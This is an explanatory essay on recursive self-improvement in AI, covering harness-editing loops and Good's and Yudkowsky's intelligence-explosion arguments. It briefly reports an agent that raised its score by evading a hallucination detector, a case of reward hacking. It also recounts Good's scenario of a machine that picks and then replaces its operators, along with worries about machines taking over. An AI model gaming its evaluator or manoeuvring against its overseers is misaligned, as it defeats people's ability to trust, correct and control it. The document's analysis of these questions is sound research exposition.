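# Recursive self-improvement in AI from I. J. Good (1965) to 2026: what has changed and what has not

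## What self-improvement means and which parts it needs

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system can improve the way it improves itself, so that each round of change helps the next. In its best-known early statement, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". The idea remained theoretical for decades because nobody had a system that could plausibly attempt it, but parts of it are now routine engineering. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 on systems that revise their own answers, train on data they generated, edit the software around them or carry out AI research. About three quarters of those papers date from 2026.

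Researchers use "self-improvement" to mean very different things. We need a few terms to tell these meanings apart, and we can introduce nearly all of them with the ordinary example of an AI system that fixes a bug in someone else's software.

### A coding agent fixes a bug

Suppose a website's login page rejects correct passwords, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine how it turns input into output, and they do not change while it works on the bug. The model cannot open a file or run a program on its own, but only produce text that requests these steps.

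The harness carries out the step. It is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and order of work, and many papers call it a "scaffold". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request. The model returns either a message for the developer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an agent fixing a login bug might read several files, run the project's tests to see which fail, edit the code, rerun the tests, clean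 up a style error and run the tests once more.

A model is an agent when it runs in a harness in this way, acting and then continuing from the results, rather than answering a single question.

An agent's skill can depend on its harness more than people expect. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long repair may involve hundreds of tool calls, so the Codex harness shortens the history when it gets too long. A better rule for shortening it could make the agent better at long repairs without any change to the model's weights.

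An evaluator is whatever decides whether a change is an improvement. Here, the project's tests are the evaluator. Chen and colleagues also count proof checkers, human raters and language models that act as judges as evaluators. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a score, and it applies an evaluator to the agent itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one example, SWE-bench, which gives a model a real codebase and bug report and counts the repair as a success if it passes the project's own tests. Models went from solving a few percent of these tasks to nearly all of them in two years.

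Getting the login page to work improves the website but leaves the agent unchanged. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent at time $t$ as a pair, $(\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\Sigma$ for the harness. The pair excludes the temporary state of the current job, such as intermediate plans and the conversation so far, which the system normally discards when the job ends. They count only lasting changes to $\theta$ or $\Sigma$ as self-improvement. Suppose the agent discovers halfway through a job that the tests are in an oddly named folder. It works faster for the rest of the session but has to search again next time. If it saves the folder's name to a memory file that the harness loads at every start, it has changed $\Sigma$ and therefore improved itself a little.

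### The loop in five steps

Now suppose the developers point the agent at its own harness. They have noticed that it often makes a last edit and stops without running the tests again. One round of improvement would go like this:

1. Choose what may change. The developers open the agent's written instructions to editing and lock everything else. Other projects open the memory, the tools, the harness code or the weights. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction*, a newsletter article for teams that build AI products, advises them to keep permissions, security boundaries and spending limits out of the loop's reach.
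2. Propose a change. The agent goes through records of its failed repairs and drafts a new instruction: run all the tests after the last edit. A separate model or a person could draft it instead.
3. Test it. The agent works through a few hundred old bugs with the new instruction and again without it. Some of these bugs should form a held-out set, meaning tasks that play no part in drafting the change. Otherwise a change can raise the score merely by fitting the bugs that inspired it.
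4. Keep it or discard it. A rule settles this, for instance that the new version must solve more bugs than the old one and must not fail on any that the old one solved.
5. Start the next round from the result. The agent with the new instruction now does the repairs, and its failures supply the material for the next proposal.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, put the same loop into symbols. With their settings left out, it comes to

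$$A_{t+1} = R\big(A_t,\; F(P(A_t))\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the agent in round $t$. $P$ builds a changed version of it, $F$ attaches feedback to that version, and $R$ compares the result with the old agent and determines what goes on to round $t+1$. What may change is one of the settings of $P$. The detail to notice is that $P$ works on the agent and also draws on the agent's own resources to do so. A change in round 3 can therefore affect how the proposal in round 4 comes about. It need not, and the difference between self-improvement and its recursive form lies there.

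The third step is the most fragile. Gradient Flow mentions an experiment in which an agent's score for avoiding made-up statements rose because the agent had learned to evade the detector, though it still made things up as often as before. This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

People can also take part in the loop to different degrees. A programmer may review every change, or an automatic evaluator may score the changes while people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use. In a fully closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its changes with no human review. Chen and colleagues found that almost all the work in their survey has an automatic evaluator and a human auditor, and that closed loops are rare everywhere.

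### Four meanings of one phrase

Ordinary learning is the oldest form of what people call self-improvement. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program used the results of its play to change how it played later. Ren and colleagues class it as only a learning system because its learning rule never changed. Samuel chose what could change, wrote the rule for changing it and set the measure of success, and the program applied the rule. Most training of today's language models fits the same description, on a much larger scale.

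In self-improvement proper, the system helps work out the change. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) describes Self-Harness, a method in which a model groups its failed runs by cause and then proposes narrow edits to its own harness. The method keeps an edit only if scores don't fall on either the tasks that exposed the weakness or a held-out set. With one model, MiniMax M2.5, the share of held-out tasks solved rose from 40.5% to 61.9% without any change to the weights. People still decide which parts of the harness can be edited, and they supply the tests, the acceptance rule and the fixed sequence of grouping, proposing and checking. Because the model drafts its edits while running in the harness it is editing, a better harness might also lead to better edits, but the reported gain is in solving tasks rather than in finding edits.

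*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives a test for recursive self-improvement: a change that the system keeps must alter how it produces the next improvement. The Self-Taught Optimizer (2023), which Weng also describes, is an early program that passes. It starts with an "improver", a short program that uses a language model to improve a given piece of code, as measured by a given scoring function. It then runs the improver on the improver's own code, and the new version improves its own code in the next round. People choose the practice tasks and the scoring function, and the language model stays fixed.

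Chen and colleagues would still not call the Self-Taught Optimizer open-ended recursive self-improvement, because they reserve that name for systems that also rewrite the criteria by which they judge a change, with no fixed standard outside the loop. This strict definition excludes a system that becomes steadily better at finding improvements under a test it cannot change, which is close to what most people worry or hope about. A weaker requirement, that the way of finding improvements itself improves, is more useful for classifying actual programs.

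Even that test depends on what counts as the improver. An entry on the subject on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, describes human progress so far as self-improvement without recursion, because people pass on knowledge but keep the brains they were born with. That is right if the improver is the brain, but if it is a whole society, the process has been recursive for a long time, because writing, printing and the controlled experiment all improved how people find improvements.

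AI-assisted AI development, finally, means that people build the next model with the current one's help. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. People there still choose the goals and the problems, which is the first step of the loop. They also do part of the testing. According to Der Spiegel (2026), the company's developers have to check the code line by line. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and it wrote in the same essay that this had not yet happened.

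Whether such work counts as recursive self-improvement is disputed. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, objects that AI doing AI research is importantly different from the original meaning. He takes that meaning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who in 2008 wrote of an AI that rewrites the algorithm it runs on. Good's earlier account describes a machine that designs other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that Good's argument concerns feedback in the development of a technology, and that people, AI agents, automatic tests and computing hardware could complete that feedback loop together without any one program rewriting itself. On this reading, Anthropic's engineers and their agents could form part of a recursive loop. The 80% figure does not establish that they do, since AI's share of the labour could grow without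 progress ever feeding on itself. Establishing it would take evidence that the gains from one cycle increase the capacity for the next.

Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, dropped the term "recursive self-improvement" from their technical work because people use it so inconsistently. They decided to ask how strong the feedback is instead. They noted that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the making of better models, and others only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth or for growth without people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists the definitions from Good onward in chronological order, and most of the terms in that list were never adopted by anyone other than the people who coined them.

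### The same loop with three results

The strength of self-improvement matters more than the label, as a simple example shows. A system starts with a score of 100, and its first round of improvement adds 10 points. The table shows how its score changes under different assumptions about later rounds.

| After round | Every gain is 10 | Each gain is 10% larger than the last | Each gain is half the last |
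|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 115 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 119.4 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 120.0 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 | 120.0 |

Gains that grow by 10% compound like interest, so the score after $n$ rounds is $100 \times 1.1^n$. Gains that halve add up to $10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots$, which approaches 20, so the score approaches 120 but never reaches it. In every column the system goes through the same five steps and keeps a real improvement each time. The columns differ only in their returns, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement makes possible.

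A recursive system may become better at finding improvements while the remaining ones become harder to find. If the difficulty grows faster than the skill, its scores will look like the last column. The Alignment Forum entry is therefore too quick to link the columns to the definitions, with plain self-improvement giving a steady succession of gains and recursion making each gain larger than the one before. Scores can even fall under recursion. Weng reports that the Self-Taught Optimizer raised average performance from round to round with GPT-4 but lowered it with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, though the recursive structure was the same.

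It is also hard to tell from early results which column a system is in. After two rounds, the steady system scores 120 and the compounding one 121, a difference too small for most benchmarks to detect reliably. By round 20, the compounding system's score is more than twice the steady one's. Experiments that stop after a few rounds can therefore show that a loop works without showing how it will perform in the long run.

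The rounds counted in the table have no fixed length. Ten rounds might take an afternoon if each is an edit to a prompt, or many years if each is a new model trained from scratch. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the length of a round the "generation time" and treats it as a central quantity. In its mathematics, growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, which would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero.

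## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1951 to 1965

Good expected self-improving machines to follow the compounding column and to complete each round of improvement quickly. He developed this argument over about fourteen years in a book review, a lecture, an essay and a long paper. He was a mathematician, born in London in 1916, who served in the Second World War as main statistician to codebreaking teams at Bletchley Park, including one under Alan Turing, and used some of the first electronic computers there (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*).

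### Von Neumann's threshold and Turing's forecast

Two other founders of computing came close to the idea before him. In lectures of December 1949, which came out only after his death, von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, took up a puzzle about machines that build machines. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, so one would expect each generation of machines to be simpler than the last. Yet living things have produced descendants far more complicated than themselves. He concluded that there must be a critical size. Below it, complexity dwindles from builder to product. Above it, a machine can build others that are more complex and more capable than itself, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of elementary parts. (The exact wording is uncertain, since the editor, Arthur Burks, had to reconstruct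 much of the text from a poor typescript of a lost recording.)

The builder in these lectures reads a description of a machine and assembles that machine from loose parts. It can build anything it has a description of, including itself, but it cannot work out which description would produce a better machine. In living things, better designs arise through chance variation and natural selection. Good proposed that intelligence could produce them instead.

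Turing expected machines to surpass humans by learning. In 1951 he predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI. Turing added that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

### From programming to an "explosion"

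In the same year, Good reviewed a book on computers by Douglas Hartree for a statistical journal. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it "could do its own programming". He did not describe what would happen after that, though he later cited the review as an early source for the idea of an intelligence explosion. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code under human direction, so the ability to program did not turn out to be the dividing line by itself.

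Good described the explosion itself in a lecture on the perceptron, an early artificial neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), defines learning first. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns, in Good's sense, if it modifies the procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of modifying is itself a procedure, which he called a procedure of type II, and an organisation that improves this method through experience shows "learning of type II". He noted that higher types could be defined in the same way.

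In a program that plays draughts, for example, the ordinary procedure chooses moves. A type II procedure might change, after each game, how much more the program values a king than a plain piece. A program with such a rule learns, as Samuel's did. If the program then detected that it was changing these values too sharply after a single defeat, and made smaller changes from then on, that would be learning of type II. This is very nearly what the modern test for recursive self-improvement requires.

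Good describes the explosion several pages later, without mentioning type II learning. He argues that once people have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. The lecture describes two loops, a system that improves its own way of learning and a machine that designs its successor, but Good does not connect them. In the part on learning, he also asks how a machine could recognise that it had improved, which is the job of an evaluator.

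Good also expected a sudden change for a reason that does not depend on feedback. He thought that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near some critical size. People would therefore have no very good machines for a long time and, soon afterwards, a great many exceedingly good ones. He valued work on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen this transition and give people time to adapt.

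That premise has not held up well. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts, recounts that by 1986 a program for configuring computer orders, with nothing like general intelligence, was saving its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, an estimated $40 million a year. Good himself soon acknowledged that machines with only "a modicum of intelligence" and an immense memory might transform research and trade. If machines are useful at every stage of their development, a sudden transition has to come from the feedback alone.

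### The lizard and the baby Newton

Good's remark about a modicum of intelligence comes from his 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, which also contains his most detailed account of how the explosion could come about. He began with the fact that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts" and handicapped by a small brain. He thought that anyone who could build that could probably build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

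The inference treats evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty, which is doubtful. In the IBM lecture Good had called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind", so a step that took evolution a long time need not take engineers a long time, and one that evolution made quickly might take them longer. Computing had also already departed from the order he proposed. Programs could play draughts by 1962, as he mentions in the same essay, but nobody had built a machine with the abilities of a lizard.

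Good used "explosive" to describe development far faster than any science had ever undergone. He expected medicine, for instance, to make major advances every month. This is a weaker claim than runaway growth of intelligence, because one generation of very able machines could speed up medicine enormously without designing a second generation.

Good also considered a machine too selfish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This bears on the dispute over the name "recursive self-improvement", because he accepted growth within a single machine as just as good a route to an intelligence explosion as a series of machines.

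### The argument of 1965

The famous version takes up one paragraph of a long paper, most of which is about memory and meaning in the brain. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, had it substantially finished by 1963. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
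2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Step 1 is a definition, so it can't be false, but it requires more than the argument needs. A machine that was far better than any person at designing machines but bad at poetry would do just as well. In his IBM lecture, Good had required only a machine that was "good enough". If the argument works at all, the explosion could begin before any machine met the 1965 definition.

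Step 2 is true of design in the narrow sense, but building a better machine also takes parts, money and trials, and some of these do not come faster when the designer thinks faster. Good wrote that people would find the right settings for the first machine by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". He gave no reason to think the machine could develop its successors without experiments.

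The first two steps show that the machine is a far better designer than any person. If people built it, it should therefore be able to improve on their work, which gives step 3. This requires one small added assumption, that their work was not already close to the best possible.

The main gap is between steps 3 and 4. If $I_n$ is the ability of the $n$th machine in the series and $T_n$ is the time needed to produce the next one, the argument so far gives only $I_2 > I_1$, a single improvement. An explosion requires large improvements to continue over many rounds and the times $T_n$ to stay short.

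Suppose every machine is 10% more able than the one before it and the first redesign takes a year. If each redesign takes half as long as the previous one, the total time in years is $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots$, so any number of redesigns fits within two years. If each takes twice as long, five redesigns take 31 years and produce a machine only 61% more able than the first, and ten take 1,023 years. Steps 1 to 3 hold in both cases, but only the halving times produce an explosion.

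So the argument also needs the premise that better designers will keep finding improvements fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding them. Instead of stating this premise, Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Later defenders of the idea have had to argue for the premise separately.

### How well Good supported the missing premise

The 1965 paper comes closest to offering support in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the cost.

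This is a guess about returns, and he gave no evidence for it there. He may have based it on an argument in his 1962 essay. If Newton's brain differs only slightly from anyone else's, a slightly more expensive machine should be enough to turn ordinary ability into genius. That may be right, but it only supports a machine as capable as Newton. An ultraintelligent machine must by definition far surpass him, and the small differences between human brains are little evidence of what lies beyond the best of them.

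Size is also a poor guide to intelligence. In the same paper, Good cited an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a human being, and joked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. If they are not, intelligence depends on how a brain is organised, and doubling the money spent on components might add very little intelligence.

Even a correct guess would cover only one doubling. Suppose every doubling of cost buys an equal step in intelligence. Ten steps then multiply the cost by 1,024, which would take the $100 million machine of the IBM lecture to about $100 billion. To avoid this increase, the machines would have to find cheaper designs as well as more intelligent ones. Good imagined a "far more economical" successor in 1962, but he had no estimate of how much cheaper it would be, or of how many times machines could repeat the reduction in cost.

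He had better grounds for expecting speed. He thought electronic components would work perhaps a million times as fast as neurons, and in the 1962 essay he noted that machines could communicate closely enough to act as one, while human committees depend on speech. Both points make a short $T_n$ more plausible wherever thinking takes up most of the time, but neither is evidence about how large each gain would be.

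Good's 1962 essay also includes doubts that his 1965 argument leaves out. He considered whether machine intelligence has a "ceiling" and judged it "odds on" that it does not. If there was one, he added, the main hope for an explosive development would be specially bred men and women. In a note, he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might run into unsolvable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can, though he thought there were better explanations for why human brains are no larger.

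An editor's comment printed with the essay raised a different difficulty, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The example was psychical research, but the point applies to any field, including the design of intelligent machines. If the problems kept getting harder, they could slow the series until nobody would call it an explosion, even if it were still far below any ceiling that would stop it altogether.

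### The machine he expected, and when

Good described the machine in more detail than the explosion. He assumed that it would contain a very large artificial neural network, because the brain works so much in parallel, and he suggested linking the artificial neurons with tiny short-range radios. An ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval system would assist it. Training would use reward and punishment, much like raising a child. A connection that contributed to a success would have a small chance of strengthening by one step, and one that went unused for long enough would have a small chance of weakening by one step.

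The machine would also have to be very good at ordinary language, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Good expected it to translate, and perhaps to write fine prose and poetry at high speed.

Much of this was a good forecast. Today's leading models are large neural networks with great skill in language, and reinforcement is part of their training, although they first learn by predicting text and their neurons are not connected by radio. But this success does not support Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. He expected a neural network because of comparisons between brains and computers, which have no bearing on how fast such a network could improve its successors.

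Good also expected a stage before ultraintelligence in which people and machines working very closely together would produce the best intellectual results. He thought their achievements by about 1980 would attract large grants for further work. This stage resembles what the previous section called AI-assisted AI development, but in Good's account the partnership speeds up progress by attracting funding, and he did not describe it as part of the explosion.

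His dates changed from one text to the next. Muehlhauser collected them, including the one from Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*:

| Year of text | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½: about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | The educated "baby Newton" and explosive science | 1978, at a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion |
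| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | "More probable than not" within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his single-year guess 16 years later, and even the latest of these dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. He was optimistic for his time, but not alone. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. The missed dates suggest that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but they don't test his argument, which is about what happens after such a machine exists.

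### "Docile enough"

Good opened his 1965 paper with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He estimated the machine's value, half-seriously, from an economist's judgment that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good thought a million times that figure might not be extravagant for the machine, "although the sign is uncertain".

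Good expresses the same uncertainty about the sign in his best-known sentence, where he writes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that quotations often drop this condition. The condition is strange because people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, so they would need to trust its answer before they had any independent means of control.

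Good did not think that a switch would solve this. In a passage that lukeprog quotes from the 1970 paper, the machine recommends its own operators, arranges good pay for them, prefers older men with no fear of losing their jobs and eventually replaces them with robots. Good concluded that people had to watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. He had already written in 1959 that the important thing would be to give machines the aim of serving human beings, and that the outcome might be either a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He did not explain how to give them that aim. In 1970 he called for an association to deal with the dangers.

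By 1998 Good was more pessimistic. When he received a pioneer award from the IEEE Computer Society, he supplied a short biography in the third person, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's longtime assistant. In it, Good recalls the opening line of the 1965 paper and writes that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, attributes the change to a belief that machines would amend their own programming and slip out of control, but in the lines Gray quotes, Good instead says that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

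So Good changed his mind about the likely outcome of an intelligence explosion, but not about whether one would happen. He had also once been hopeful about that competition. In 1962 he supposed that if America and Russia each built such a machine, the two machines might meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, which he saw as a possible route to world government.

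## Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of recursive self-improvement

Good expected one machine to design the next, but he did not explain how it would find the better design. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a single program could improve itself by reading its own source code, working out what each part contributes to its thinking, and writing better parts. On his website, Yudkowsky presents this as what Good meant by an intelligence explosion. Good did allow for a machine that improves itself, but Yudkowsky added the detailed account of how it would do so.

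### Seed AI

Yudkowsky developed the idea on internet mailing lists. In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) told the Extropians, a list for enthusiasts of radical technology, that he had invented the term "seed AI", which he defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Another member asked how he was going to make a program "understand" anything. It was a good question, because the hard part is knowing which changes would help. Any program can open the file that holds its code and change a few characters, but nearly every such change will break it.

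Yudkowsky proposed that people build a "seed AI", a program that would then improve itself. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) assumed that such a program would enhance itself until it could "decide what to do next". Yudkowsky was very confident at this stage. When he announced a long paper on how to build a seed AI, in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), he wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The essay "General Intelligence and Seed AI" followed in 2001. Yudkowsky did not yet have a program that could think, but *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) listed the first goals for one based on the essay. Its parts should first work in isolation and then together produce one "choreographed" thought that the programmers had planned in advance.

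In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky divided a mind into code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, with each level built on the one before. A person can examine their own deliberation but not the nerve cells underneath it, whereas a seed AI could in principle examine every level down to the code.

Yudkowsky later argued that a program could improve itself more easily than people can. People can't trace how the wiring of their hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, affects their performance at work, so they don't know what to change. Even if they could redesign the genes that build the brain, they would have to wait about 18 years for each new generation to grow up. A program could replace one of its own algorithms and use the new one immediately. It might also have a natural sense for code, which humans lack. He compared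 human programmers to people with no visual cortex trying to paint a picture pixel by pixel.

All of this assumes that the important parts of the mind are written in a form that someone can read. That was a reasonable guess in 2001, but it was wrong about the AI systems that succeeded.

Yudkowsky also distinguished "weak" self-improvement, in which an outside process of fixed power does the improving, from "strong" self-improvement, in which the improver itself gains power. In *Re: Seed AI milestones*, a post to the SL4 mailing list, he concluded that the known cases of steady growth were no guide to the strong kind because they were all weak. Strong self-improvement might be slower than exponential at first and faster later.

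### Why growth might come in jumps

In late 2008 Yudkowsky set out the theory again on the blog Overcoming Bias, this time as a list of reasons why a machine's intelligence might grow unevenly. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with cascades, in which one development happens to make a different one possible. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and records of debt to writing. These steps sped up history without anyone having to think faster.

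A cycle is a cascade that repeats the same step. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of graphite and uranium. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor $k$ is the average number of splits that each split causes. Fermi calculated that $k$ would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57. With layer 57 in place and the control rods far enough out, $k$ was 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes.

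If 1,000 atoms split, about $1000 \times k^n$ will split $n$ generations later. After 10,000 generations, that number is two or three if $k$ is 0.9994 and about 400,000 if $k$ is 1.0006, so a tiny difference in the material determines whether the reaction dies out or grows.

Yudkowsky likewise asked how many further improvements each improvement to a self-improving AI sets off. This number is $k$ in the table at the end of the first section, where it is 1 in the column of equal gains, 1.1 in the compounding column and 0.5 in the column where the gains halve. He warned that for an AI $k$ could only be a rough average, because an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code over and over.

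The comparison with Fermi's reactor is useful because it shows that a smooth process can have a sharp threshold, but it doesn't show whether self-improvement has one or how far away it is. Fermi could calculate the threshold from a physical model, and Yudkowsky had no such model for AI, as one reader pointed out in a comment on the essay.

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did in physics. He imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, then to add 6 to odd numbers, and so on through hundreds of special cases without ever reaching general addition. Natural selection works rather like this, through small changes to whatever already exists. An AI with insight into its own design could skip most of the special cases.

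The next day, in *Recursion, Magic* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he explained why recursion alone isn't enough. An optimising compiler makes other programs run faster, and it can also process its own code. Suppose this makes it 20% faster, and that a faster compiler finds proportionally more improvements in the time it has. On the next pass it finds 1.2 times as many, for a total speedup of 24%, and the pass after that brings the total to 24.8%. The total approaches 25%, because each gain produces a further gain only a fifth as large. EURISKO, a 1980s program that could modify even its rules for modifying rules, also ran out of useful changes.

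The last item on his list was "magic", meaning methods that nobody today would think of. People in the nineteenth century might have predicted flying machines but not nanotechnology, and a mind smarter than ours would surprise us in the same way. This is a reason to be more uncertain about the speed of self-improvement rather than to expect it to be fast, because a smarter mind might also run into obstacles that nobody today would think of.

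### Five levels, with the lowest rewriting the highest

Yudkowsky's central essay, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, appeared on 1 December 2008 and is now a chapter of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). It sorts everything that goes into solving a problem into five levels.

| Level | What it is | In humans | In an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | Whatever builds the mind | Natural selection | Its programmers, and later the AI itself |
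| Cognitive | The algorithms that do the thinking | Neural circuitry | Its core algorithms |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Scientific method, mathematics | The same, learned or built in |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works | The same |
| Object level | The problem in hand | Building a bridge | Writing a chess program |

When an engineer designs a bridge, each level in the table influences only the levels below it. Evolution produced the brain, humans used it to develop science, science produced a theory of gravity, and the engineer applies that theory. The finished bridge doesn't change any of the levels above it, and neither does a chess program written by an AI.

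Suppose somebody asks the AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI works on this as it would any other problem at the bottom of the table, using the knowledge and algorithms it has. But it stores its own memories with the algorithm it is trying to improve, so if it finds a better one, it can install it and have a better memory for the next problem. The AI has then done the job that natural selection did for humans, so the object level and the metacognitive level have become the same.

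Yudkowsky thought that nothing in history had improved its own source of improvement in this way. What a cat learns is lost when it dies and has no effect on how natural selection works. Scientists have greatly improved the way people use their brains, but they have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. In both cases, the improvements don't change the part that does most of the improving. He read the historical record as showing that natural selection, working at constant strength, had improved brains at a steady or slightly accelerating pace, and that human brains, themselves unchanged, had then built up knowledge and technology exponentially or somewhat faster.

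He illustrated the effect of closing the loop with a bond that pays \$10 a year. An investor who spends the interest has received \$20 after two years and \$30 after three, while one who buys more bonds with it earns compound interest. In symbols, he replaced

$$y = f(t) \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{dy}{dt} = f(y).$$

In the first equation, output depends only on elapsed time, while in the second, its growth rate depends on how much has already accumulated. With $f(y) = m \cdot y$, the straight line $y = m \cdot t$ becomes the exponential curve $y = e^{m \cdot t}$. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could predict the course of a real AI by solving such equations. He meant them to show why past trends might not continue once the output of a process starts to drive the process.

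### Why he expected a stall or an explosion

Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI "should either flatline or blow up". Each level feeds the next, so feeding the result back to the top would magnify any tendency to grow or fade. Steady progress at a pace people could follow would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns, which he called an "extremely narrow" keyhole. He expected a young AI to stall whenever its programmers stopped helping, until its improvements became large enough to set off others. It would then far surpass everything else within weeks or even hours, a process he called "foom".

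Yudkowsky drew his evidence against a permanent stall from evolution. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, so human intelligence did not require a hundred times the hardware. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* also did not take ten times as long as the step before it. Returns apparently did not diminish as the human brain evolved, even though natural selection works without insight.

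This is evidence, but only about intelligence below the human level, and an AI that designs AIs as well as people do would start at that level. Yudkowsky conceded that intelligent design might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. He found this possibility contrived, and asked why the easy improvements should run out near the human level rather than far above it. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a ceiling at human ability, but it doesn't answer the milder view that improvements get harder without ever reaching a ceiling.

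Even in Yudkowsky's own mathematics, steady growth without an explosion is also possible under a wider range of conditions than he suggested. In the equation $dy/dt = \sqrt{y}$, greater ability speeds up progress, but less than proportionally. Starting from 1, ability reaches 36 after 10 units of time and 121 after 20. Growth continues indefinitely without exploding because each doubling takes longer than the last. Any other power between 0 and 1 gives the same general pattern, so the exponent doesn't need to be finely tuned. Yudkowsky could still answer that a unit of time for a computer might be an hour, in which case people would experience even this slowing growth as a sudden jump, but the jump would then be due to the machine's speed rather than the shape of the curve.

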